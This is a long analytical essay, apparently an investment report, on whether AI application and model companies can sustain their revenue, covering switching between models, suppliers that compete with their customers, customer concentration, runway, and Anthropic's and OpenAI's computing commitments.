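The stock market provided a rough test in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best closed ones. Taboga compares closing share prices on 15 and 17 July. Two listed Chinese developers that depend on their models fell sharply, Zhipu by 35.1% and MiniMax by 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also publish strong open models but own clouds, apps and customer relationships, fell by 0.7% and 1.3%. Taboga does not treat the falls as effects of the release, because other news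 moved prices that week, including a repricing of chip companies and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Moonshot soon had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computers to meet demand.

The theory implies that application companies are in a weak position, because their ideas are usually easy to copy and other firms own the models, the chips and the best sales channels. An application company can still own its place in a customer's daily work, including the approvals, connections and records that build up there. Firm B has some of this, but Firm A has very little because its subscribers sign up with a card and work alone.

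### The claim that speed is the only advantage

Some investors think that the search for barriers is misguided. Kim (2025), in *In Consumer AI, Momentum Is the Moat*, wrote for a16z that consumer AI has no lasting barriers at present, so what matters is how fast a company can launch, grow and win attention. Aspiring for Intelligence made the same case for start-ups in general in 2026, calling execution the only moat. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

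1. Models and tools change every few weeks, so a special feature soon becomes ordinary.
2. Rivals can buy the same models, so no start-up has the technology to itself.
3. A company can therefore stay ahead only by improving its product sooner than its rivals do.
4. Buyers notice only a few of the many products on offer, and the company in front gets most of their attention.
5. Speed is therefore the one advantage that a young AI company can have.

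Tunguz (2026) calculates in *The AI Colander* that a leading model keeps its place for an average of 41 days. At that pace, the lead would change about 36 more times before the end of 2030.

But rivals can buy the same coding agents that let one start-up ship a new version every week, so speed is a benefit but not a barrier to competitors. Because each lead is short, the company in front must also renew it many times. A company with a 95% chance of staying ahead in each of those 36 rounds would have only a 16% chance of leading throughout. Kim accepts that even a company that has broken away must keep working harder than its competitors, which suggests that it would lose its lead if it eased off.

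The best argument for valuing speed is that it leads to longer-lasting advantages. A company that arrives first may shape its customers' habits, gather data about their work and sign up the partners who reach other customers. The high ratings from people who started with ChatGPT fit this argument. If it is right, an investor should look for those habits, data and partners directly. Firm A has been fast, yet subscribers who joined in early 2026 left sooner than those who joined in 2025, so its speed does not seem to be creating habits.

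Aspiring for Intelligence also cites revenue in response to sceptics who called running models for others a commodity business. It reports annual recurring revenue above $1 billion each at Fireworks and Together AI, and above $800 million at Baseten. These figures show that the sceptics badly underestimated demand, but not whether providers selling the same models will compete away their profits, which was the original worry. The newsletter also lists only companies that succeeded.

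The venture firm SignalFire agrees that start-ups rarely have real barriers, but its *Moats are for castles* (2026) argues that advantages form late, after years of solving a problem through several generations of models, and that founders who try to show one early are mostly performing for investors. SignalFire would ask instead whether the company's part of the industry will exist in ten years, and whether its product would become more or less valuable if models improved dramatically tomorrow. It expects computing and testing tools to last, but doubts that attractive interfaces built on someone else's model will. Heavybit similarly tells founders raising their first rounds to look for customers and not worry about a moat.

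This is sound advice about a company with ten customers, but it is less convincing for Firms A and B. In Helmer's scheme, scale, network effects and switching costs tend to appear while a company is growing fast, and brand and know-how come later. Both firms have just quadrupled their revenue, so the first three should be starting to show. If they aren't, an advantage could still come later, but that is true of any company, and 2030 is only four years away. SignalFire's ten-year question is also hard to answer. For example, independent providers are now among the fastest-growing companies in the business of running models, which many people expected the big cloud companies to take over.

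### How readily buyers change models

Purchase data are better evidence than arguments about barriers. Much of the research uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models through a single format, which makes switching models unusually easy.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked daily usage of 249 models there from January to April 2025 and examined three releases. New models gained users quickly, and their usage settled within weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor dropped, but use of rivals' models did not visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew without an obvious fall in use of other models. Two popular coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, used several companies' models at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its demand even though Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much per input token and scored higher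 on a coding benchmark. These were before-and-after comparisons, so other events in the same weeks could have affected the results.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to December 2025 and adds records from companies using Microsoft's Azure cloud. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in the year. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability, but their share of usage fell from 45% in August to about 25% in December.

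In the Azure records, by contrast, more than half of the companies used a single model in any given month, and most of the rest sent over 90% of their work to one model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that companies mostly try other models without coming to rely on them. However, Azure offered few closed models besides OpenAI's at the time, and a company that used one model on Azure and Claude through Amazon would have looked like a single-model customer.

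Comparing hosts that sell the same model is a better guide to what happens when one seller raises its price than comparing different models, because more expensive models are usually better and their quality hides some of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues compared hosts selling the same open model and found that a host charging 10% more handled about 10% fewer tokens. OpenRouter and a16z's *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens unrelated to Bessemer's report of the same name, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. It concluded that the leading developers have pricing power. Some of the difference between hosts may still come from OpenRouter's own software, which sends work to cheaper hosts when customers leave the choice open.

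The OpenRouter study also found that most groups of users stopped using a model quickly. The groups with the best retention, which started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, still had about 40% of their members five months later. a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* argues that such users stay because the model was the first to solve a problem they had. Some of DeepSeek's users left and then came back, which suggests that it is easy both to leave a model and to return to it.

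Tunguz compares the 40% with roughly 90% for ordinary software, but this understates how well developers keep customers. The study follows individual models, so a user who moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to a newer Claude would count as lost even though Anthropic had kept the customer. Large companies also change models more often than suppliers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) gives second-hand figures showing that 11% of corporate teams changed supplier in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from a supplier they already had. But a developer can keep nearly all its customers and still lose half its market share. OpenAI's share of corporate spending on models fell from 50% to 27% over the two years to 2025, mostly because customers added other suppliers.

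The newest figures show faster change. Taboga estimates weekly usage on OpenRouter, in trillions of tokens, and the part that went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models | Four US developers' closed models | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

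Between January and July 2026, the four companies' share of usage fell by almost two-thirds, even though usage of their models nearly tripled. Their share of spending must have fallen less. Taboga cites mid-2025 average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. If those prices still held and all the other models were open, the four companies would have received about 93% of spending in January and 70% in July.

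OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and start-ups, which can switch models more easily than a bank could, and they do so when the saving is large enough. Taboga mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

### What easy switching means for developers and applications

For model developers, the studies suggest that customers are fairly loyal to a company's series of models but not to any single model. A developer can keep its customers as long as its next model is competitive, but it could lose a great deal of usage within months after a poor generation or two. Cheap open models also put pressure on its prices. *How should AI be priced?*, by economists at the Toulouse School of Economics, presents an economic model in which customers who gain little from AI move to open models, those who gain most stay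 with the premium ones, and the developer does best by cutting prices for the people in between. A leading developer could therefore stay large while earning less on its ordinary work.

Application companies benefit from being able to switch to whichever model is cheapest or best that month, but their rivals can switch just as easily. In Bessemer's survey, 79% of respondents expected the leading models to converge in quality, and 87% expected value to go to applications. The second expectation does not follow from the first, because cheap and similar models raise an application company's profits only if something stops its competitors from passing the savings on to customers.

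Suppose convergence halved Firm A's model fees, from $75 million to $37.5 million, and competition forced it to pass the full saving on to subscribers through lower prices. Firm A would still make $25 million of gross profit, but its revenue would fall to $62.5 million, so it would no longer meet the revenue condition for durability even with the same subscribers.

It is also unclear whether the applications that would capture this value exist yet. asator's *KI ist anders* quotes a 2026 version of the market study, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, which describes the products that make models usable as still in their infancy in all but a few industries. The 87% were mostly predicting that unproven companies would succeed.

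### Four thought experiments

An investor can rarely watch a company's barriers being tested, but can imagine the test and then look for past events that resemble it.

The first test is whether a company's advantage would survive if every rival had an equally good model. Jasper, a start-up that sold AI writing software, faced this situation. It had reached a valuation of $1.5 billion by late 2022, but the quality of its product came from a general model that others could also use. In Hosanagar's account, the launch of ChatGPT undercut it almost overnight. Jasper had real customers and revenue, but what it sold was about to become widely available. ChatGPT was also free at launch, so we can't tell from Jasper's history whether the well-funded competitor or the free price did more damage.

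The financial-data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT on its own archive, and the model beat OpenAI's GPT-3 at financial tasks. According to Hosanagar, newer general models overtook it within a year. Rivals could therefore match the archive's benefit without having the archive. Better models will still need a supplier of live data, such as Bloomberg, because their training can't include prices or company filings that appear afterward.

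Firm A is in much the same position as Jasper was, because its rivals can already buy the models it uses. Its subscribers would lose some saved work and a familiar interface if they left. Firm B would keep its connections to clients' systems and its approvals from their security staff. It could also adopt the better model, so it might even benefit.

If either firm raised its price by 30% and its rivals did not, it could lose 23% of its customers and keep the same revenue. Awan and colleagues asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do after a 25% rise. About 35% said they would switch to a competitor or give up AI tools, and another 22% would move to a cheaper plan. If Firm A lost 35% of its subscribers after its 30% rise, its revenue would fall to about $85 million, while its gross profit would rise from $25 million to about $36 million. It would be a better business but would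 still fail the definition of durability. The survey is a weak guide because most respondents came from online technology forums and people do not always do what they say they will.

Firm B's client would pay an extra $150,000 a year, double the $75,000 that its switching cost can protect. If an equally good rival existed, the client would leave at its next renewal. It would probably accept a 10% rise, so Firm B has a real but low barrier.

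The effect is different when the whole market loses a discount that investors or model developers were funding. The newsletter writer imwillma warns that founders need to know whether demand would survive that loss. If model fees rose by a third, Firm A's cost of revenue would rise from $75 million to $100 million, and it would need a 25% price rise to recover its gross profit. Its rivals would also need to raise prices, so its subscribers would gain nothing by switching, and the relevant survey figure is the 15% who would stop using AI tools altogether. If Firm A lost that share of its subscribers, it would have about $107 million of revenue, but its gross profit would fall to about $21 million. Firm B would need a price rise of only 13%.

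A price rise by one company tests its barrier, because customers can switch to a rival, while a rise across the market tests the benefit, because their only alternative is to do without. On these figures, people want what Firm A sells but have little reason to choose Firm A over its rivals.

In the last event, a large firm copies the product and includes it in a subscription that customers already have. A model developer could do this as easily as an office-software company. Firm A's subscribers would then be choosing between paying $20 a month and paying nothing extra. Firm B's switching cost can protect it from a slightly cheaper rival but not from a free one, because its client could spend $300,000 on the move, save $500,000 a year, and recover the cost in about seven months.

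Firm B would have to rely on a better product or on the large firm's reluctance to compete. Helmer calls the second counter-positioning, where a newcomer sells in a way that an established firm could copy only by damaging its existing business. If Firm B charges for each finished piece of work and its clients then need fewer office staff, a competitor that charges per user would lose revenue by copying Firm B. That protection ends once the competitor decides the loss is worth taking.

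Large firms can also copy badly. Cursor and Cognition grew even though GitHub's assistant had most of the advantages a large firm has over a start-up. Jasper, by contrast, faced a free product that was also very good. For Firm B, the best evidence of a durable advantage would be renewals by clients that already had a similar tool from Microsoft or Google at no extra charge. If most of them still pay $500,000 a year, Firm B offers something that the large firm has not managed to copy.

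## Dependence on suppliers, large customers and new funding

A company with loyal customers and a fair margin can still fail if a supplier raises its prices or launches a rival product, a large customer leaves, or investors refuse to put in more money.

### When a supplier becomes a competitor

Application companies usually pay model developers far more than it costs to serve them. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 serving the tokens its customers bought, against revenue of $16.28 billion. That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, which would explain the 85% margin that Palazzolo gives.

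Suppose a legal start-up spends $40 a month on Claude for each lawyer and charges the lawyer $150. At the average rate, that usage costs Anthropic about $6. If Anthropic sold its own legal tool for $40 a month, it would make the same $34 per lawyer that it makes now through the start-up. The start-up could match that price only by giving up its entire gross profit. Anthropic would also have to pay people to build, test and sell the tool, so its advantage would be smaller, but still large.

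Spellbook, the legal start-up whose founder attacked contracted ARR, came to compete with one of its own suppliers. Its software reviews and edits contracts inside Microsoft Word. Jordan Weir, a senior engineer there, said in an Anthropic case study that he had used Anthropic's models for many of Spellbook's features because they had often been well ahead of everyone else's. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic released 12 plugins in May for fields such as corporate and employment law, and wanted to become a major direct provider of legal technology. According to a Forbes report from November that Sacra cites, Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Claude for Legal entered contract review.

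Spellbook's testing must have made the move easier. Its engineers use Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to draft criteria for a good answer, have legal experts check the criteria, and then see which other models come closest to meeting them. They also run the same contract review ten times and score how consistently the model flags the same issues. Without such tests, a company would learn that a new supplier's model was worse only after its customers noticed.

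But changing supplier did not free Spellbook from suppliers that compete with it. OpenAI had already released Astra for Law, a model tailored to legal work, on 17 September (Ambrogi, 2026, *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal*). Four weeks later Microsoft launched more than 20 legal skills for its Copilot assistant, including contract review and drafting. It was the fourth AI giant in five months to build legal products (Ambrogi, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*). Microsoft also owns Word, the program in which customers use Spellbook.

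The new competitors are cheap. Pajkovic (2026) acknowledges in *Why Lawyers are Switching to Claude AI*, an article on Spellbook's own website, that a Claude seat costs a fraction of an enterprise legal AI seat, but adds that Claude has no market benchmark data. The investment firm Activant Capital notes that Anthropic includes Claude for Legal in its existing plans, so a law firm that already pays for Claude gets the legal tools at no extra charge.

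There is little sign so far that this has hurt Spellbook's sales. Sacra's *AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos* reports that lawyers were taking about 200 demos a week in December and 450 a week after the news about Claude's legal tools. These figures come from the company and count demos, not sales. Companies can also use gifts to attract people to demos. In November, Spellbook's website was offering an Oura smart ring with a demo.

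Other start-ups in the same position also seem to be holding up. The chief executive of Harvey, a larger legal start-up, said Anthropic's tool had not changed Harvey's strategy and that its customers still benefited from using Anthropic's models (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool*). Rogo and Hebbia, which automate the work of junior bankers, kept increasing their revenue despite the threat from Claude for Finance, according to The Information's *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms*. But in a market growing this fast, a start-up can increase its revenue while losing market share to its supplier, so renewals by customers who already pay for Claude would be better evidence than revenue growth.

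### Cursor's way out

Cursor faced the same conflict earlier, when it was buying models from Anthropic while competing with Claude Code. It responded by developing its own model, Composer. Later versions of Composer start from an open-weight model, and because Cursor has already downloaded that model, no supplier can raise the price of it.

Cursor still needs someone to publish the next good open-weight model, and model developers can stop releasing weights at any time. They might sell some models and give away the weights of others, as Meta has done. According to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, Meta released a frontier model for sale in October 2026 and gave away the weights of a different model three days later.

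Cursor is also no longer an independent private company. SpaceX, which develops AI models as well as rockets, completed its purchase of Cursor's maker, Anysphere, on 14 August 2026. Anysphere became a wholly owned subsidiary, and its shareholders received SpaceX shares instead of cash (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). The deal's implied value was $60 billion (Nordqvist, 2026; Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Cursor said it would now have access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips and could build stronger models that cost less to run (Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*).

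SpaceX's purchase of Cursor largely solves Cursor's supply problem, since SpaceX has both models and computers. Few start-ups can expect a similar offer. The purchase also makes Cursor harder to judge, because SpaceX may never publish what Cursor's customers pay. Programmers who want a neutral choice of models may also worry about which ones SpaceX will favour.

### What a price rise does to Firm A

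A supplier can do serious damage by raising its prices, even if it never launches a rival product. Firm A's cost of revenue is $75 million, of which $60 million is fees to one model developer and the rest is hosting, card charges and support. If the developer raises its prices by 20%, the fees rise to $72 million and Firm A's gross profit falls from $25 million to $13 million. Each new dollar of annual revenue would still cost $1 of advertising to win, but would bring in only 18 cents of gross profit before the subscriber left, down from 35 cents.

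Firm B is much less exposed. If model fees were also four-fifths of its $40 million cost of revenue, the same rise would cost it $6.4 million, about a ninth of its gross profit.

Firm A could recover its $12 million by raising its own prices by 12%, if no subscribers left. It could also move a third of its work to a model that costs half as much. An investor could use a test like Spellbook's to find out whether subscribers would notice the change, which is the most useful thing to learn about Firm A's supplier.

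List prices for tokens have mostly fallen, but customers can still end up paying more. Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock said in May 2026 that a jump in spending on models came largely from providers charging more, CIO Dive reports. One reason is that discounts can run out. Large buyers get discounts by promising to spend millions of dollars a year, and Anthropic is strict once they have used up what they bought, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*. They must then negotiate a new agreement or pay the higher price, managers at three software firms said (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Anthropic’s Hard Cap vs OpenAI’s Soft Touch*).

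Such a limit affects fast-growing companies first. Suppose an application company buys enough tokens to last twelve months at its current rate of use, at a 20% discount, and its use then grows 12% a month. The tokens will run out during the eighth month. Without the discount, the company pays 25% more for every token after that, a bigger rise than the one that halved Firm A's gross profit.

Competition between developers limits how hard any of them can push customers on price. OpenAI has been more willing to give discounts, and *AI: Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity* (Parekh, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI has cut prices for Replit, the training company DataCamp and an American bank. Rippling, which sells software for managing staff, moved its coding work from Anthropic to OpenAI. Buyers of that size can bargain, but a company spending $100,000 a year probably can't.

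Many firms expect to use open-weight models to reduce their dependence on model suppliers. In Bessemer's survey, 57% of firms relied on closed models, and 36% expected to in future. These expectations are weak evidence because firms may not act on them, and the share of work on OpenRouter going to open models fell in late 2025 before rising sharply in 2026. Being able to switch to an open model still helps a company that never does, because a developer has less reason to raise its price if it knows a customer can leave.

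### Customers who are too large to lose

Customer concentration is the share of a company's revenue that comes from its largest customers. Four laboratories account for 80% of Firm C's revenue, and the largest customer alone accounts for 40%.

If the largest laboratory left, Firm C's revenue would drop from $100 million to $60 million. At the same 35% margin, its gross profit would drop from $35 million to $21 million. With $30 million of other staff costs, the $5 million surplus would become a $9 million loss. The remaining customers would have to spend two-thirds more to replace the lost revenue.

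The laboratory can do Firm C a good deal of harm without leaving. If it demanded a 20% discount, Firm C would still do the same work and pay the same people, so the whole $8 million would come out of gross profit and leave the firm losing $3 million a year. Firm C would probably agree anyway, because refusing could cost it $14 million.

Concentration also makes forecasting harder. If each customer has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, a firm with 400 equal customers will keep roughly half of them after four years, and it can plan for that. Firm C can't rely on such an average, because its largest customer will either stay or leave. The chance that all four laboratories stay for four years is about 7% if their decisions are unrelated. Their decisions are probably related, since all four compete in the same market and may cut their data budgets at the same time.

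Scale AI shows the risk of depending on large customers. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Google, Scale's largest customer, had spent about $150 million with it in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. After Meta paid about $14 billion for nearly half of Scale, Google made plans to take its work elsewhere. Google's share of revenue understated the risk, because the deal gave several customers a reason to leave at once. In July, Scale laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, although its chief executive also blamed expanding too fast.

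Rivals such as Mercor could compete for that work, but they sell to the same few laboratories. An investor in Mercor would learn more from its sales by customer than from its growth rate.

Contracts can make customer concentration less dangerous. CoreWeave reported in its prospectus that Microsoft supplied 62% of its revenue in 2024, a higher share than Firm C gets from its largest laboratory. But Firm C's laboratories place one order at a time, while nearly all of CoreWeave's revenue came from multi-year contracts under which customers pay for capacity whether or not they use it. CoreWeave's risk is mainly that a customer cannot pay or does not renew.

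Anthropic's revenue is moderately concentrated and has very little contractual protection. According to Sacra, Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none supplied more than 10%. The top five's share was 21% in the third quarter, which implies that it was about 29% in the first half. This fall is a good sign, provided it didn't happen simply because the biggest buyers had started to cut back.

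*Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) reports that both of these large customers want to rely less on other firms' AI. Both sell their own models, so they have a reason to switch to them even if Claude is better.

Losing its top five customers would have cost Anthropic about $3.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter. If serving them cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue, its adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion would have become a loss of about $0.5 billion. The loss might have been smaller, because Anthropic was paying high prices for short-term computing and could have bought less of it.

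### Runway

A company that loses money depends on its investors as well as its customers. Its runway is the time it has before the cash runs out:

Runway in months = cash ÷ monthly cash loss

Firm A makes $25 million of gross profit a year, spends $72 million on advertising to keep its revenue level, and pays $30 million for staff. It loses $77 million a year, or about $6.4 million a month. Its $120 million in the bank would last about 19 months, or about 16 months if model prices rose 20%. At today's prices it needs about $308 million to reach the end of 2030, so it must raise at least another $188 million just to keep its revenue level.

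Firm A could stop advertising and cut its loss to $5 million a year at first, but half its revenue would be gone within twelve months, so its long runway would be of little use. Firm B makes $30 million a year after paying its staff and needs only $8 million of new revenue a year to stay level, so it can reach 2030 without new funding.

The formula assumes that the monthly loss stays the same. That assumption fails for companies with fixed purchase commitments, which are contracts to pay for a stated amount of something, usually computing, whether or not the buyer uses it. A company with $120 million in cash that loses $5 million a month, including $2 million for computing, appears to have a runway of 24 months. But if it has agreed to pay $5 million a month for computing from the second year, and its sales don't grow, it will lose $8 million a month from then on and run out of cash after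 about 19 and a half months.

### Anthropic's $895 billion

Anthropic seems to have no runway problem, because its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. But Sacra reports that its commitments, including leases that had not started, totalled about $895.4 billion by the time of the amended filing on 2 November. That is far more than the $146.6 billion of liquidity Anthropic had at the end of September, which consisted of $95.6 billion of cash, $36.3 billion of short-term investments and $14.8 billion that it could borrow.

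Anthropic's commitments are six times its liquidity, but the payments run until 2045. In the first twelve months, $69.8 billion falls due, less than half of its liquidity. About $447.5 billion falls due before 2031. That leaves about $378 billion for October 2027 through the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year, compared with computing expense that was running at about $39 billion a year in the third quarter.

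The listing added more cash. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, or between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees. The table uses the middle of that range and shows what would happen if revenue never rose above October's rate of $81 billion a year, and if it settled a quarter below that. Both cases assume that costs other than computing stay at about $18 billion a year, the third-quarter level excluding share-based pay and donation matching.

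| October 2026 to December 2030 | Revenue stays at $81 billion a year | Revenue a quarter lower |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue left after other costs | $268 billion | $182 billion |
| Committed payments | $448 billion | $448 billion |
| Shortfall | $180 billion | $266 billion |
| Liquidity plus the share sale | $206 billion | $206 billion |
| Left at the end of 2030 | $26 billion | −$60 billion |

On these rough figures, if Anthropic stopped growing today, it could just about pay its bills until the end of 2030, but it would have little cash left and about $448 billion of commitments due after that. If revenue fell by a quarter, it would need another $60 billion and would have to raise it while its business was shrinking. To cover its payments from revenue alone after 2027, it would need revenue of about $134 billion a year, two-thirds more than October's rate. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing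 that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, Kahn reports.

The test could be wrong in either direction. Some commitments are less binding than the total suggests. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but Cape Fear Advisors found in SpaceX's prospectus that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic's total counts that contract in full, it includes about $40 billion, of which less than $4 billion is fixed. Other contracts are much firmer, such as a 20-year lease on a data centre in Kentucky. In the other direction, Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing than it has signed for.

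The cancellation clause is also a risk for Anthropic, because SpaceX now owns Cursor, a competitor, and could withdraw its computers with three months' warning. Much of Anthropic's other computing comes from companies with similar conflicts. Kahn reports that the first version of the filing listed at least $389.9 billion of cloud purchases from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. Amazon and Google are also investors, so they have reasons to keep Anthropic going, but Google and Microsoft sell rival assistants.

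### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI has not gone public and publishes no comparable total. Altman said in November 2025 that its commitments came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the first covers a longer period, the second is a plan, and neither comes from audited accounts.

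Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites figures from The Information that put OpenAI's first-quarter 2026 revenue at about $5.7 billion and its operating margin at about −122%, a loss of roughly $7 billion. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. If the two measures match, the loss fell from 122% to 109% of revenue but grew by about $4 billion. Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion in the third quarter, although the two companies may adjust for different things.

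A loss of $10.9 billion a quarter is about $3.6 billion a month. If OpenAI's cash loss was about that size, each $100 billion of cash would last it a little over two years. It would therefore need to raise several very large rounds before 2030 or move quickly towards profit. It could reduce its losses by spending less on new models, but it might then lose customers. OpenAI easily passes the durability test on revenue, but it is unclear whether it can avoid needing ever larger rescues.

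### The case for committing early

Developers defend their commitments by arguing that computing is scarce and that those who wait pay more or go without. Anthropic did pay extra for short-term computing in the third quarter, and Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers because it lacked computing capacity.

The argument can be put as a calculation. A company that commits pays for all of its capacity, while a company that waits pays a higher price only for what it needs:

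Share of capacity that must be used = long-term price ÷ short-term price

If short-term computing costs 50% more than computing committed to in advance, committing is cheaper as long as the company uses more than two-thirds of what it has bought. Anthropic used all its own capacity in the third quarter and had to buy more, which suggests it had committed to too little.

But the two prices depend on demand, which the calculation leaves out. If customers lose interest in AI, many companies will have spare computers at once, and short-term prices will collapse. The company with commitments will then be using half its capacity while its rivals rent the same chips for less than it pays. The losses from early commitments in bad years are therefore much larger than the savings in good years. That risk is reasonable for a company with plenty of cash, but not for one with 19 months of runway.

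Suppliers have also begun to carry some of the risk. Cape Fear Advisors found that a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic has borrowed about $35 billion, and the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. Harrison Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, says in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that Nvidia is similarly backing large debts for OpenAI, which will buy Nvidia's chips in return. Such guarantees make borrowing cheaper, but they protect the lenders. If a developer misses its payments, it still loses its chips, and its supplier loses both money and a customer.

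### Raising money after the autumn of 2026

Investors became more cautious about AI in the last months of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, The Next Web reported, and an index of chip companies lost about a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. In late November, Reuters reported, the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to financial risks. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make trouble at one firm more likely to spread to others.

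Compute-rental companies are the most exposed to tighter funding, since they buy their chips largely with debt and must keep refinancing it. Patience writes that CoreWeave, for example, had a difficult October because interest rates were rising while it was borrowing heavily.

When listed companies' share prices fall, a private application company keeps its cash but has to sell new shares at a lower price. Its investors expect to sell their shares one day to the public or to a listed buyer, so they pay less when listed companies are worth less. If Firm A wants to raise $154 million to cover two years of losses, it sells 15% of the company at a post-money valuation of $1 billion. At $400 million it sells 39%, and it will need to do the same again before 2030. Existing shareholders may prefer to sell the business, and staff whose shares have lost most of their value may leave.

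Money is still available, as Anthropic's listing two weeks after the 5 November fall shows. But venture money was already going into fewer deals, so funding is more likely to become selective than to stop altogether. The strongest companies would keep raising money on good terms, while investors would now ask companies like Firm A about retention and margins first.

The timing of a funding round matters as much as the price. A company with three years of cash can wait for a better market, but Firm A has to raise money by mid-2028, whatever the market is like. If it needs two more rounds before the end of 2030 and has an 80% chance of raising each, it has a 64% chance of raising both. A bad market that affected both rounds would lower that chance further.

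Firm C makes a small profit and does not need investors, but the laboratories that buy its data do. If the largest of them failed to raise its next funding round and halved its orders, Firm C's revenue would fall by $20 million and its $5 million profit would become a $2 million loss, even if the quality of its data had not changed.

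## How often very fast growth has lasted

A base rate is how often something happened in a comparable group in the past. If 60 of 100 similar companies still earned at least their starting revenue four years later, the base rate for doing so is 60%. A forecaster starts from that figure and adjusts it for evidence about the particular company. Without a starting figure, it is hard to know how much Firm B's 92% retention or Anthropic's short-notice contracts should change a forecast.

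Most research on growth measures whether fast growers keep growing fast. Durability requires much less, since a company only has to keep its current revenue. But continued growth matters for a company that, like Anthropic, has committed to spending more than it now earns.

### Listed companies, 1951 to 1998

In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003) tracked the sales and profits of American listed companies for up to ten years. Each year from 1951 to 1997, they included every company with usable accounts at year-end, about 2,900 a year on average. They measured growth per share, with dividends reinvested, because that is what an investor holding one share would experience.

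Very fast growth was much rarer over several years than over one. The fastest 2% of companies raised their sales by at least 122% in a single year. Over five years, a company needed only 40% a year to be in the top 2%, and over ten years only 28%.

The researchers then counted how many companies beat the median growth rate every year for several years in a row. By luck alone, 3.1% of companies (one in 32) would do so for five years. For sales, 6.3% did, about twice as many, but for profits 3.0% did. Of the companies whose sales growth had beaten the median for three years, 22.8% beat it for another three, compared with 12.5% by luck. For profits, the figure was 12.5%, the same as by luck.

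Chan and colleagues suggest that it is easier to keep sales growing than profits because a company can cut prices or offer customers easier credit, both of which reduce the profit on each sale. Firm A's quadrupled revenue is therefore some evidence that its revenue will keep growing, but hardly any evidence about its profits.

Measuring growth per share makes the comparison with AI companies imperfect, because young AI companies sell a lot of new shares. A company that doubles both its revenue and its number of shares has not grown on this measure.

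The same data give a rough base rate for keeping revenue. Interpolating between the published percentiles suggests that about 17% of the companies still listed after five years had lower sales per share than at the start. Only about 1,880 of the original 2,900 were still listed, so roughly 1,560 companies, or 54% of the starting group, were still listed and had at least maintained their sales per share. If all the missing companies had maintained theirs too, the figure would be 89%. The true base rate is somewhere between the two. Narrowing that range would require knowing what happened to most of the missing companies, since buyers take over healthy businesses as well as failing ones.

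### One-hit wonders

Fast growth was even less persistent among private companies in Sweden. In *Are high-growth firms one-hit wonders?*, Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2015) used 432,689 observations from 1998 to 2008 and defined high-growth firms as the 1% with the fastest percentage growth in staff over three years. These firms had typically been growing more slowly in the three years before, and very few were high-growth firms again in the three years after.

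How often very fast growth lasts depends heavily on how growth is measured. *Who persistently creates jobs?* (Erhardt, 2017) cites a Swedish study that measured it in two ways. Of the 1% of firms with the fastest proportional growth, 1.49% were in the top 1% again in the next period, barely more than the 1% expected by chance. Of the 1% that added the most employees, 31.67% did so.

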